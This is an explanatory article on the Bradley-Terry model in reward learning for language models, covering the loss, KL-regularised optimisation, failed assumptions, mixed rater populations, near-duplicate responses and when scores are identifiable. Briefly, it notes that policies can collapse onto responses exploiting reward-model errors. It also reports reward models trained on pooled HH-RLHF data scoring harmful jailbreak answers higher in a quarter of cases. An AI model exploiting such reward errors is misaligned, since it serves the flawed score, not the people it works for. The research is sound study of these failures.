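# Bradley-Terry preference models in reward learning: how data size, coverage and label noise shape the learned reward

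## What is the Bradley-Terry model and how is a reward learned with it?

The Bradley-Terry model is a probability model for paired comparisons. It gives each item a number and uses the numbers of any two items to calculate the probability that one beats the other, whether the items are chess players in a game or wines a taster is comparing. Statisticians mostly use the model to estimate these numbers from a record of wins and losses, by finding the numbers that make the record most probable. Since 2017, AI researchers have used it in this way to learn a reward, a numerical measure of how good a system's output is, from people's judgements that one output is better than another. They then adjust the system to produce outputs that earn a high reward, so errors in the learned reward can affect the system's behaviour. The size of those errors depends on how many comparisons people made, which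 outputs they compared, and how often they gave the wrong label.

### Strengths, scores and log-odds

In its oldest form the model gives each item a positive strength. If item A has strength $a$ and item B has strength $b$, the probability that A wins is

$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. An item of strength 30 beats one of strength 10 just as often, because only the ratio of their strengths matters.

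Most recent work uses the logarithm of the strength instead, which may be any number, positive or negative. This is the item's score. Write $s_A = \log a$ and $s_B = \log b$ (natural logarithms throughout), divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $a$, and the formula becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps every number to a probability between 0 and 1 and equals one half at zero. The term in brackets is the score gap.

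The gap has a simple meaning. The odds of A beating B are $p/(1-p)$, which works out as $a/b$, and the logarithm of $a/b$ is $s_A - s_B$. So the score gap is the log-odds of the preference, and anyone who fits scores is fitting log-odds. (Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the gaps, and so all the predictions, as they were.)

Suppose three items A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0. A scores 1 higher than B, so the odds that A beats B are about 2.72 to 1, a probability of 0.73. B has the same chance against C. A scores 2 higher than C, so the odds that A beats C are about 7.39 to 1, a probability of 0.88. Because log-odds add, we can predict A against C from the odds for the other two pairs, even without any direct comparisons of A and C.

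The Bradley-Terry model needs much less data than estimating a separate probability for every pair of items. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that $n$ items form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, but the model has only $n-1$ free parameters. For 100 items, that is 99 parameters instead of 4,950. However, real preferences may not follow the additive pattern the model assumes.

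### Where the formula comes from

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929, in a paper on how to compute the results of tournaments. He called the parameters *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom the model is named, formalised it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same model from his choice axiom, which holds that the relative likelihood of picking one option over another stays the same when other options are added or removed. Under this axiom, people choose options with probabilities proportional to their strengths, and for two options this is $a/(a+b)$ again.

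An older alternative to the Bradley-Terry model comes from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that a judge perceives each item's value with a random error and picks whichever item seems larger at that moment. In the usual version of his model, the errors follow a Gaussian bell curve. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, start from the same assumption but let the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on one side. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

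The logistic and Gaussian versions give similar probabilities on close pairs. If both are scaled to give the stronger item a 0.73 chance of winning at a gap of 1, then at a gap of 2 the logistic curve gives 0.88 and the Gaussian 0.89. They differ more when the gap is large. At a gap of 5, the weaker item wins about one time in 150 under the logistic curve and about one time in 1,000 under the Gaussian.

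### From a list of items to a reward function

A tournament has a fixed list of players who each play many games, whereas a language model can give a practically unlimited number of responses. A separate score for every response in the data would not help us score a new response, which nobody has compared with anything.

Researchers therefore replace the list of scores with a function $r(x, y)$ that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score. The probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is then

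$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The function, called the reward model, is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that returns a single number instead of probabilities for the next word. Because all responses share one set of weights, the reward model can also score prompts and responses that appear in no comparison, an ability Fang and colleagues highlight. Sharing weights also makes the quality of the reward depend heavily on what the data contains.

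Each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with an explanation and a new deadline; the other advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. The label records only that the polite draft is better, not how much better it is or whether either response is good.

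Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons even though each one provides little information. A rater may not know whether a response deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1, but still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate or safer. Raters can also compare answers that they could not have written.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues published a way to train AI systems from comparisons, for tasks where a reward function is difficult to write by hand. Ouyang and colleagues made it popular in 2022 with language models that follow instructions. In their version, developers first train the language model to imitate good answers, then fit a reward model to comparisons, then optimise the language model against that reward. The approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

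In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues still presented the recipe as the standard pipeline, with the Bradley-Terry loss in the middle stage. In the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls RLHF an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems. However, Zeng and colleagues note that developers have had success on reasoning tasks with methods that need no estimated reward model.

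### The loss, and what one training step does

The training data consist of triples: a prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). Write $\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ for the gap between them. Under the model, the recorded label had probability $\sigma(\Delta)$. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of scores under which all the recorded labels together are most probable. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is a product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into the search for a minimum. Averaged over the data, the result is the loss that developers minimise,

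$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the weights of the reward model. Zhao describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and a statistician would recognise it at once.

Items A and B from above have scores 2 and 1. If the labeller chose A, the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.731$, or 0.313. If the labeller chose B, the chosen item's score minus the rejected item's is $-1$, and the loss is $-\log 0.269$, or 1.313. For any pair, the two possible losses differ by exactly the gap between the scores, which is 1 here. With a gap of 5, a label that contradicts the scores gives a loss 5 higher than a label that agrees with them.

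To see how the weights change, differentiate. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, so by the chain rule the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\phi L = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_w) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_l)\big].$$

Each training step moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, which raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the rejected one. The size of these changes is proportional to $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, the probability that the reward model gave the opposite label before the step.

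| Current scores | Labeller chooses | Probability the model gave this label | Loss | Size of push, $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | the higher | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 2 and 1 | the lower | 0.27 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 2 and 0 | the higher | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 0 | the lower | 0.12 | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| equal | either | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

Pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change it. Most of the change comes from labels that contradict its ranking, and the update follows the same formula whether the model or the labeller was wrong.

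The pushes also explain how the gap comes to reflect the share of people who prefer A to B. Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 73 choose A. At a gap of 1, 73 pushes of 0.27 widen the gap and 27 pushes of 0.73 narrow it. Each set totals about 19.7, so the gap doesn't change. If other pairs don't affect it, the gap for a pair with many comparisons settles at the log-odds of the observed share. A pair with only one label has no opposing pushes to balance, so the reward model has to combine information from similar pairs.

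A neural reward model pools information from different comparisons through its shared weights. A training step on the pair A and B changes weights that every score depends on, so it also changes the scores of other responses, including many that no labeller has seen. If the model were just a list of separate scores, the same step would change only the scores of A and B.

### Putting the reward to use

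In reinforcement learning, a system that produces responses is called a policy, which is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to each prompt $x$. Developers commonly use a reward model in two ways to get better responses from a policy.

Best-of-N needs no further training. The developer draws N responses to a prompt, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the draws are A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0, the user sees A.

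Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Pure maximisation of the score would be risky. The reward model is only an estimate, and as Zhao explains, a policy under no restraint can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score highly because of the reward model's errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

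$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The average runs over responses drawn from the policy itself, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The policy then maximises the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, where the developer sets $\beta$, the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

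$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference policy, tilted towards high scores.

Suppose A, B and C are the only possible responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, for an average score of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the solution gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which raises the average score to 1.58 with a KL divergence of 0.27. Halving $\beta$ changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, with an average score of 1.85 and a KL divergence of 0.66. Developers can't compute the solution this way for a real language model, because the sum in $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response. Instead, they approximate it by drawing samples, scoring them and updating the policy in small steps, often with an algorithm called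 proximal policy optimisation.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so the user would still see A if A, B and C had scores of 20, 10 and 0. Reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. Doubling every gap has the same effect on the solution as halving $\beta$, so the policy moves further from the reference than the developer intended, even though the reward model ranks every pair correctly. How often a reward model picks the better of two responses is therefore an incomplete measure of its quality.

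Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the same Bradley-Terry model to the same comparisons without a separate reward network. It rearranges the equation for $\pi^*$ to express the score in terms of the policy, so the score gap between two responses becomes $\beta$ times the difference in their log-ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It then puts that gap into the loss above and trains the policy directly.

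## What does the model assume, and what does it learn when people do not fit it?

Reward models and direct preference optimisation both assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula combines several assumptions about raters, and any one of them can fail on its own. Training still produces a full set of scores when that happens, so a developer needs to know what those scores mean.

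### The assumptions, and cases that break them

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has one fixed score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) lists this among the conditions that developers accept, usually without saying so, when they apply the model to human labels. A reply that recommends a steakhouse suits some users but is useless to a vegetarian, and if the prompt does not mention diet, no single score is right for both.

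Under the model, the probability of a preference also depends only on the gap between two scores. This fails in sports with a home advantage, where the same two teams have different odds at different grounds. Fang and colleagues describe versions of the model with an extra term for such effects. Raters who favour whichever response appears on the left would distort preference data in the same way. The similarity of two responses can also change the odds. If two summaries are identical except for one wrong date, they may be close in overall quality, yet nearly everyone will pick the correct one. Raters could split almost evenly between two unrelated summaries with the same gap in quality.

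The S-shaped curve depends on the distribution of raters' errors, which Sun and colleagues treat as each rater's personal bias. Gaussian errors would give Thurstone's model instead. Suppose A beats B nine times in ten, and B beats C just as often. The logistic curve then implies that C beats A about one time in 82, while the Gaussian curve implies about one time in 193. Raters with Gaussian errors would violate the Bradley-Terry model only mildly, because the order of the items stays the same.

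Maximum likelihood, as developers use it, also requires independent labels. The labels in SHP-2, a dataset of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments, are clearly not independent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports that SHP-2 treats comment A as preferred to comment B if A was posted later but has a higher vote score. One comment's votes therefore help determine the label of every pair it appears in, so ten pairs that share a comment contain much less information than ten separate judgements.

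Developers also pool many people's labels and fit one set of scores to the pooled data. Suppose half the raters have scores of 6, 3 and 0 for A, B and C, while the other half don't care and choose at random. Each rater fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Together they prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73%, and A to C 75%. Given the first two figures, the model would predict 88% for A over C, so the pooled preferences do not fit it.

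Any set of Bradley-Terry scores implies a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two probabilities. Rock-paper-scissors violates this completely. A milder violation would be a group that prefers A to B at 0.9, B to C at 0.6 and A to C at 0.7. Most of its members agree on the order A, B, C, but the last figure should be at least 0.9. (The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still, since the odds must multiply, and requires 0.93.)

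Luce's choice axiom is a form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option not change the odds between two others. In the standard counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the city then adds a blue bus that differs only in color. Under Luce's rule, the odds between the car and the red bus stay at one to one, so each of the three options has a one-third probability. A real commuter would probably still drive half the time. Raters who see two responses at a time never face this three-way choice, but a similar problem arises when developers fit scores to data that contain many near-copies.

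### When scores can reproduce the preferences

Most statistical theory starts by supposing that true scores exist. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the training data instead and work out when any set of scores could match it. Write $P(x,y_1,y_2)$ for the probability that a training example has prompt $x$, chosen response $y_1$ and rejected response $y_2$. They prove that Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the preferences exactly if and only if there is a positive function $h$ such that

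$$\frac{P(x,y_1,y_2)}{P(x,y_2,y_1)} = \frac{h(x,y_1)}{h(x,y_2)}$$

for every pair that occurs in the data. The left side is the odds that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. On the right, $h$ is the strength from the oldest form of the model, and its logarithm is the score.

Multiplying the odds around any loop of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, tests the condition. The product must be 1 because the strengths cancel. In the group where half the raters choose at random, the product is about 2.4, so no scores can fit these odds.

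When the compared pairs form no loops, scores chosen freely for each response can match any preference probabilities, so a developer can't use loops to find violations of the model. Preference data for language models often look like this because, as Sun and colleagues point out, each response typically appears in only one comparison. A neural reward model still can't fit every set of probabilities, since its shared weights tie the scores of different responses together.

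Pukdee and colleagues connect the condition to how developers produce the pairs. Suppose that, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the rejected response comes independently from a distribution $p_-$. The odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ are then

$$\frac{p_+(y_1 \mid x)\,p_-(y_2 \mid x)}{p_+(y_2 \mid x)\,p_-(y_1 \mid x)},$$

which has the required form with $h = p_+/p_-$. The score is therefore $r(x,y) = \log\big(p_+(y \mid x)/p_-(y \mid x)\big)$.

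Suppose a strong language model writes the chosen responses and produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A weak one writes the rejected responses, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The scores are $\log 3$, $\log 1$ and $\log 0.2$, or 1.10, 0 and −1.61. The Bradley-Terry model fits these data perfectly, but its scores measure how much more often the strong model produces a response than the weak one does. If the strong model also writes longer answers, length will raise the score whether or not people prefer longer answers.

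Independence between the chosen and rejected responses is sufficient for preferences to fit the Bradley-Terry model, but not necessary. When a developer draws two responses from the same language model and asks a rater to choose, the chosen and rejected responses are not independent, because if the rejected one was excellent, the chosen one probably was too. The preferences may still fit, but then the theorem guarantees only that some other dataset, with independently drawn responses, would have the same preference probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence as a warning sign, for example when someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one. They concede that it is hard to test for in data as complex as text.

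### The closest model, weighted by the comparisons

When no scores fit, training finds the best compromise. For a pair with true preference probability $p$ and predicted probability $q$, the mismatch is the KL divergence between two coin flips,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a fixed multiple of this mismatch, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. With unlimited labels, training therefore returns the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences on the pairs that people compared. Even large errors on pairs that nobody compared do not affect the loss.

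They tested this with 16 artificial items whose known scores came from a small neural network. One set of labels followed the Bradley-Terry model. For the other set, they altered the preference probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, but kept the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. They then trained a network of the same design on up to 131,072 triplets.

| | Fitting data, 128 triplets | Fitting data, 131,072 triplets | Non-fitting data, 128 triplets | Non-fitting data, 131,072 triplets |
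|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in scores, against the closest model | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Error in pairwise probability | 0.069 | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.066 |

The scores approached the same target whether or not the data fit the model, as the theorem predicts. But at the largest data size, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the data did not fit, compared with 2.8 points when they did. More labels can't remove the part of the error that comes from the form of the model. The size of that part depends on how strongly the researchers altered the preferences, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how badly the model fits real human preferences.

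### A cycle, and why the choice of pairs decides the ranking

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7. The odds are 7 to 3 for each pair, so their product around the loop is about 12.7, but the Bradley-Terry model requires it to be 1. If developers collect equal numbers of labels for the three pairs, the fitted model gives A, B and C equal scores by symmetry and predicts 0.5 for every pair. It does not show that people have strong preferences within all three pairs.

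If nobody compares C with A, the two remaining pairs form no loop, so the model fits them exactly. A scores $\log(7/3) = 0.85$ above B, and B scores 0.85 above C. The gap between A and C is 1.69, so the model predicts that people prefer A to C with probability 0.84, while the true probability is 0.3.

Between these two cases, the answer depends on how often people compare each pair. The table shows this for fixed true preferences and unlimited labels, varying only how often people compare C with A relative to each of the other pairs.

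| Relative frequency of C–A comparisons | Predicted probability of A over B (true: 0.70) | Predicted probability of A over C (true: 0.30) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.84 | A, B, C |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.78 | A, B, C |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | all equal |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.42 | C, B, A |

Leaving out a different pair changes the winner. Without A–B comparisons B comes first, and without B–C comparisons C does. If the preferences had fitted the Bradley-Terry model, all of these designs would have led to the same scores. Pukdee and colleagues also study how connectivity and the size of the score gaps affect accuracy, but those factors affect how fast the scores converge, whereas leaving out a pair here changes the values they converge to.

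### Mixed populations and the Borda count

Pooled preferences can fail to fit the model even if every rater is consistent. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the causes hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is not in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, which instructions they had, or a passing mood. They prove that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here equals a response's average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared and that labels are unlimited.

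Each label raises one response's score and lowers another's during training. Training converges when these changes cancel for every response, which happens when the wins the model predicts for a response, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. Developers often add a small penalty on large scores, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) derives the exact equation with that penalty included. A higher-scoring response has a higher predicted average win rate, so the order of the scores must match the order of the observed win rates. Fang and colleagues mention a related argument for the model, which is that among all sets of pairwise probabilities with the same average results, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the highest entropy and so add the least structure beyond those averages.

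The response with the highest average win rate can differ from the one most people prefer. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, and 60% prefer A to C. But all 100 prefer B to C, so B's average win rate is 0.7 and A's is 0.6. The fitted scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The model predicts that people prefer B to A 58% of the time, but only 40% do. If the developer removes C from the data, A scores higher than B.

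Raters who understand this can exploit it. If the 60 falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls to 0.4 and their favourite, A, gets the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise such misreporting as a weakness, since voting theorists have long known that voters can gain from it under the Borda count.

Hidden context also conceals how much people care. In an example from the same paper, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 of 100 users each lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20 gain 50 units each. Mentioning the grant gains the average user 9.2 units, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, and so does the learned reward. Whether that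 is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues would often prefer a reward that reflects the average value, but they warn that a system that caters to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also show that the learned order matches the order of average value if hidden context shifts the value of every response by independent random amounts from the same distribution, under a mild extra condition. In general, though, Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recover average values from comparisons alone. Their proof uses two populations. In the first, every rater scores $b$ above $a$ by $\log 2$, or 0.69. In the second, half the raters score $b$ above $a$ by 6.91 and the other half score it 0.69 below $a$. Both populations choose $b$ two thirds of the time, so their labels have the same distribution, but the average gap is 0.69 in the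 first and 3.11 in the second. Other choices of numbers can make this difference arbitrarily large.

There is experimental evidence that pooling affects real reward models. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons that raters made for helpfulness with others made for harmlessness. When a reward model is trained on both parts, its training data does not indicate which standard applied to each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part separately and on both together, then tested them on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract a harmful answer.

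| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was a compromise between two standards, and it scored the harmful answer higher for a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. This 2023 result describes scores, not what a finished chatbot would write. The dataset was unusually cleanly divided into the two standards, whereas most datasets mix their raters' standards without recording them.

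### Near-duplicate responses

Adding a copy of an existing response can change the order of the others. Procaccia and colleagues construct a population of three types of rater, each following its own Bradley-Terry model. Together, the raters prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability 0.64, $b$ to $c$ with probability 0.64, and $c$ to $a$ with probability 0.55. The win probabilities, including 0.5 for each response against itself, add up to 1.59 for $a$, 1.50 for $b$ and 1.41 for $c$, so $a$ has the highest score.

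Adding an exact copy of $c$ changes the totals to 2.04 for $a$ and 2.14 for $b$, so $b$ takes the lead even though no rater has changed their preferences. The weighting by comparisons is again the cause. Each copy adds weight to the pairs that involve $c$, which helps $b$ because $b$ does well against $c$ and $a$ does not. If one Bradley-Terry model had fitted the whole population, the extra pairs would have agreed with the existing scores and left them unchanged.

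In a test on text, GPT-4o mini wrote answers to the request "Describe Paris" and also played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original answers, descriptions that featured romance received the highest average reward. After near-copies of some answers were added, descriptions that featured art received the highest average reward instead.

Their remedy multiplies each pair's term in the loss by two weights, one for each response. A response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies split the space around them, so together they count for about as much as one response. The researchers prove that adding a near-copy barely changes the fitted scores if raters value similar responses similarly. In the Paris experiment, the average rewards stayed roughly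 the same.

The proof requires many comparisons of every pair, which preference datasets rarely have, and the weights depend on a measure of distance between texts that the developer has to choose. Procaccia and colleagues also say that their example does not establish how common harmful near-copies are in practice. They are probably not rare, since developers often draw responses from a few language models that produce similar text. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that near-copies can change the total probability that the trained policy gives to that kind of response.

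### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues reply that much of this precision may be unnecessary. A developer uses the reward to find better responses, so the reward only has to rank them correctly, and any increasing transformation of the true reward would do that. Sun and colleagues call this property order consistency, show that the Bradley-Terry model has it, and propose a binary classifier that also has it. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs across six base language models and two datasets, and report that the classifiers work well and are more flexible.

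A simple version of such a classifier takes one response at a time and estimates the probability that raters chose it. If chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from $p_+$ and $p_-$, in equal numbers, the ideal classifier's log-odds are $\log(p_+/p_-)$, the same Bradley-Terry score that Pukdee and colleagues derive.

The argument holds up well when only the logistic curve is wrong. If raters make Gaussian errors, the gaps between rewards will be slightly wrong, but the order will still be right. The argument is weaker against the other failures, which make the order itself wrong. If every pair is compared equally often, the fraction of comparisons a response wins is its average win rate, so the ideal classifier reproduces the Borda order. For the 60 and 40 raters above, it also puts B ahead of A.

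Order is also not enough for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the result depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. An increasing transformation can greatly change these gaps, so a developer who relies on order consistency would have to check the reward's scale separately.

### Models that assume less

One way to relax the assumptions is to give each response a range of scores. The distributional reward models of Siththaranjan and colleagues return either a mean and a variance or a probability for each of several possible scores. A large variance suggests that the response's value depends on hidden context. On HH-RLHF, the visible text explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores for the mean-and-variance models trained on one standard each, but only 53% for the one trained on both. This drop revealed the mixture of standards even though the training data did not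 label it.

A developer can also judge a response by the low end of its range of scores, which penalises responses that raters disagree about. This reduced the share of cases in which the combined model preferred the harmful answer to 13.4%, from 25.1% with the standard model, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The improvement came from using the low end of the range. When judged by its ordinary scores, the same distributional model did worse than the standard model, preferring the harmful answer in 32.1% of cases.

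*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) models a response's reward as a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The probability that one response is preferred to another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first exceeds a rating drawn for the second. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the ratings follow Gumbel distributions of fixed shape. If a response divides people, its distribution of ratings can have two peaks. The model can also represent mild cycles of preference. For example, if the ratings of A are equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, those of B to be 1, 6 or 8, and those of C to be 3, 5 or 7, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

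Its 32-billion-parameter version averages 74.2 over four reward-model benchmarks, against 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. But the Bradley-Terry model scores higher on two of the four, 68.3 to 63.9 and 66.7 to 66.1. The two also start from different language models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the richer form.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a more radical change, a general preference model that represents each response by several numbers instead of one and computes the preference between two responses from both sets. Two numbers per response are enough to represent the cycle at 0.7, with A, B and C placed at equal distances around a circle so that each beats the next. In the paper's tests on preferences selected because they were cyclic, the general model captured patterns that a Bradley-Terry reward model with the same 2-billion-parameter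 base represented poorly. The difficulty comes when optimising a policy, because there may be no best response to optimise towards. In the cycle at 0.7, a policy could at most avoid losing on average, by giving A, B and C a third of the probability each.

Finally, statisticians can keep the Bradley-Terry form but fit a separate set of scores for each group of raters. This suits divided populations like the groups of 60 and 40 above. Fang and colleagues call these mixture models notoriously difficult to analyse, and the developer must still decide whose scores the system should follow.

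### Are human preferences really cyclic?

There is little direct evidence that people's preferences are intransitive, at least for responses from language models. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) presents a reward model with separate transitive and cyclic parts because raters may trade overall quality against brevity or style in ways that form loops. This is a hypothesis, supported mainly by studies of games. Measured rates of intransitivity tend to come from language models acting as judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Llama 3 8B gave intransitive answers in 10.8% of cases on two public preference datasets. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, but they also ran their transitivity tests on language models.

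Existing human data could hardly settle whether people's preferences form cycles. Most responses appear in only one comparison, so they can't be part of a cycle. Where labels come from vote counts, as in SHP-2, cycles are impossible, because if comment A has more votes than B, and B has more than C, then A must have more than C.

Even a cycle in the labels is, by itself, only weak evidence that raters have cyclic preferences. If three responses have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0 and each pair is labelled once, chance alone produces a cycle about 13% of the time. The 60 and 40 raters above would produce one 24% of the time if each pair went to a randomly chosen rater, although none of them has cyclic preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes the same point about language models, whose choices can look incoherent because they combine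 several coherent orderings.

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether individuals have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In 1969 Amos Tversky reported cyclic choices between gambles he had designed to provoke them. In 2011 Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined his data and those of many later studies, and found that most were consistent with transitive preferences that vary from moment to moment. For reward learning, differences between people are therefore a stronger objection to the Bradley-Terry model than cycles in one person's preferences. To find out how common such cycles are, researchers would need to ask the same people about all three pairs, several times each.

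## When do comparisons determine the scores at all?

Even if people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, a particular set of labels may not determine the scores. Sometimes many different sets of scores fit the labels equally well, or no set fits best because widening the gap between some scores always improves the fit. Preference data for language models usually have both problems.

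### Scores that are not unique

Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so statisticians fix the constant by convention, usually by making the scores sum to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) allows any rule that sets a weighted sum of the scores to zero, provided the weights don't sum to zero.

One such rule is enough only if the comparisons link all the items. Suppose people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare items across the two pairs. Adding 10 to the scores of A and B doesn't change the predictions for either pair, but it can move the predicted probability that A beats C from one half to almost 1. Each pair's scores can be shifted by a separate constant, and more labels on the same two pairs provide no information about the difference between the constants.

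### Scores that are not finite

Suppose someone compares A and B once and chooses A. The loss on that label is 0.313 if A's score is 1 higher than B's, 0.0067 if it is 5 higher and 0.000045 if it is 10 higher. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The same happens if A wins all of ten comparisons.

Whole groups of items can have this problem too, as Hunter (2004) explains in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*. If one group wins every comparison against another, doubling the strength of each item in the winning group makes the labels more probable. Doubling adds about 0.69 to each of those items' scores, so the gaps within the group stay the same. Each further doubling makes the labels more probable still, so no finite set of scores maximizes their probability.

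In 1957 Lester Ford Jr. published the exact condition under which the maximum likelihood estimate is finite and, once the overall constant is fixed, unique. For every way of splitting the items into two non-empty groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, there must be a chain of wins from every item to every other item.

Take four items and add one label at a time:

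| Label added | Maximum likelihood estimate | A split that violates Ford's condition |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | A infinitely far above B; C and D could be anywhere | A, B against C, D: no comparisons |
| C beats D | Infinite gaps within both pairs; nothing links the pairs | A, B against C, D: no comparisons |
| B beats C | Every gap infinite, in the order A, B, C, D | A against the rest: A never loses |
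| C beats B | B and C equal; A infinitely far above them, D infinitely far below | A against the rest: A never loses |
| D beats A | C 0.91, D 0.60, A 0.30, B 0 | None |

The third label links all four items, but a finite estimate exists only after the fifth, which also moves A from first to third place. With so few labels, a finite estimate can still be poor.

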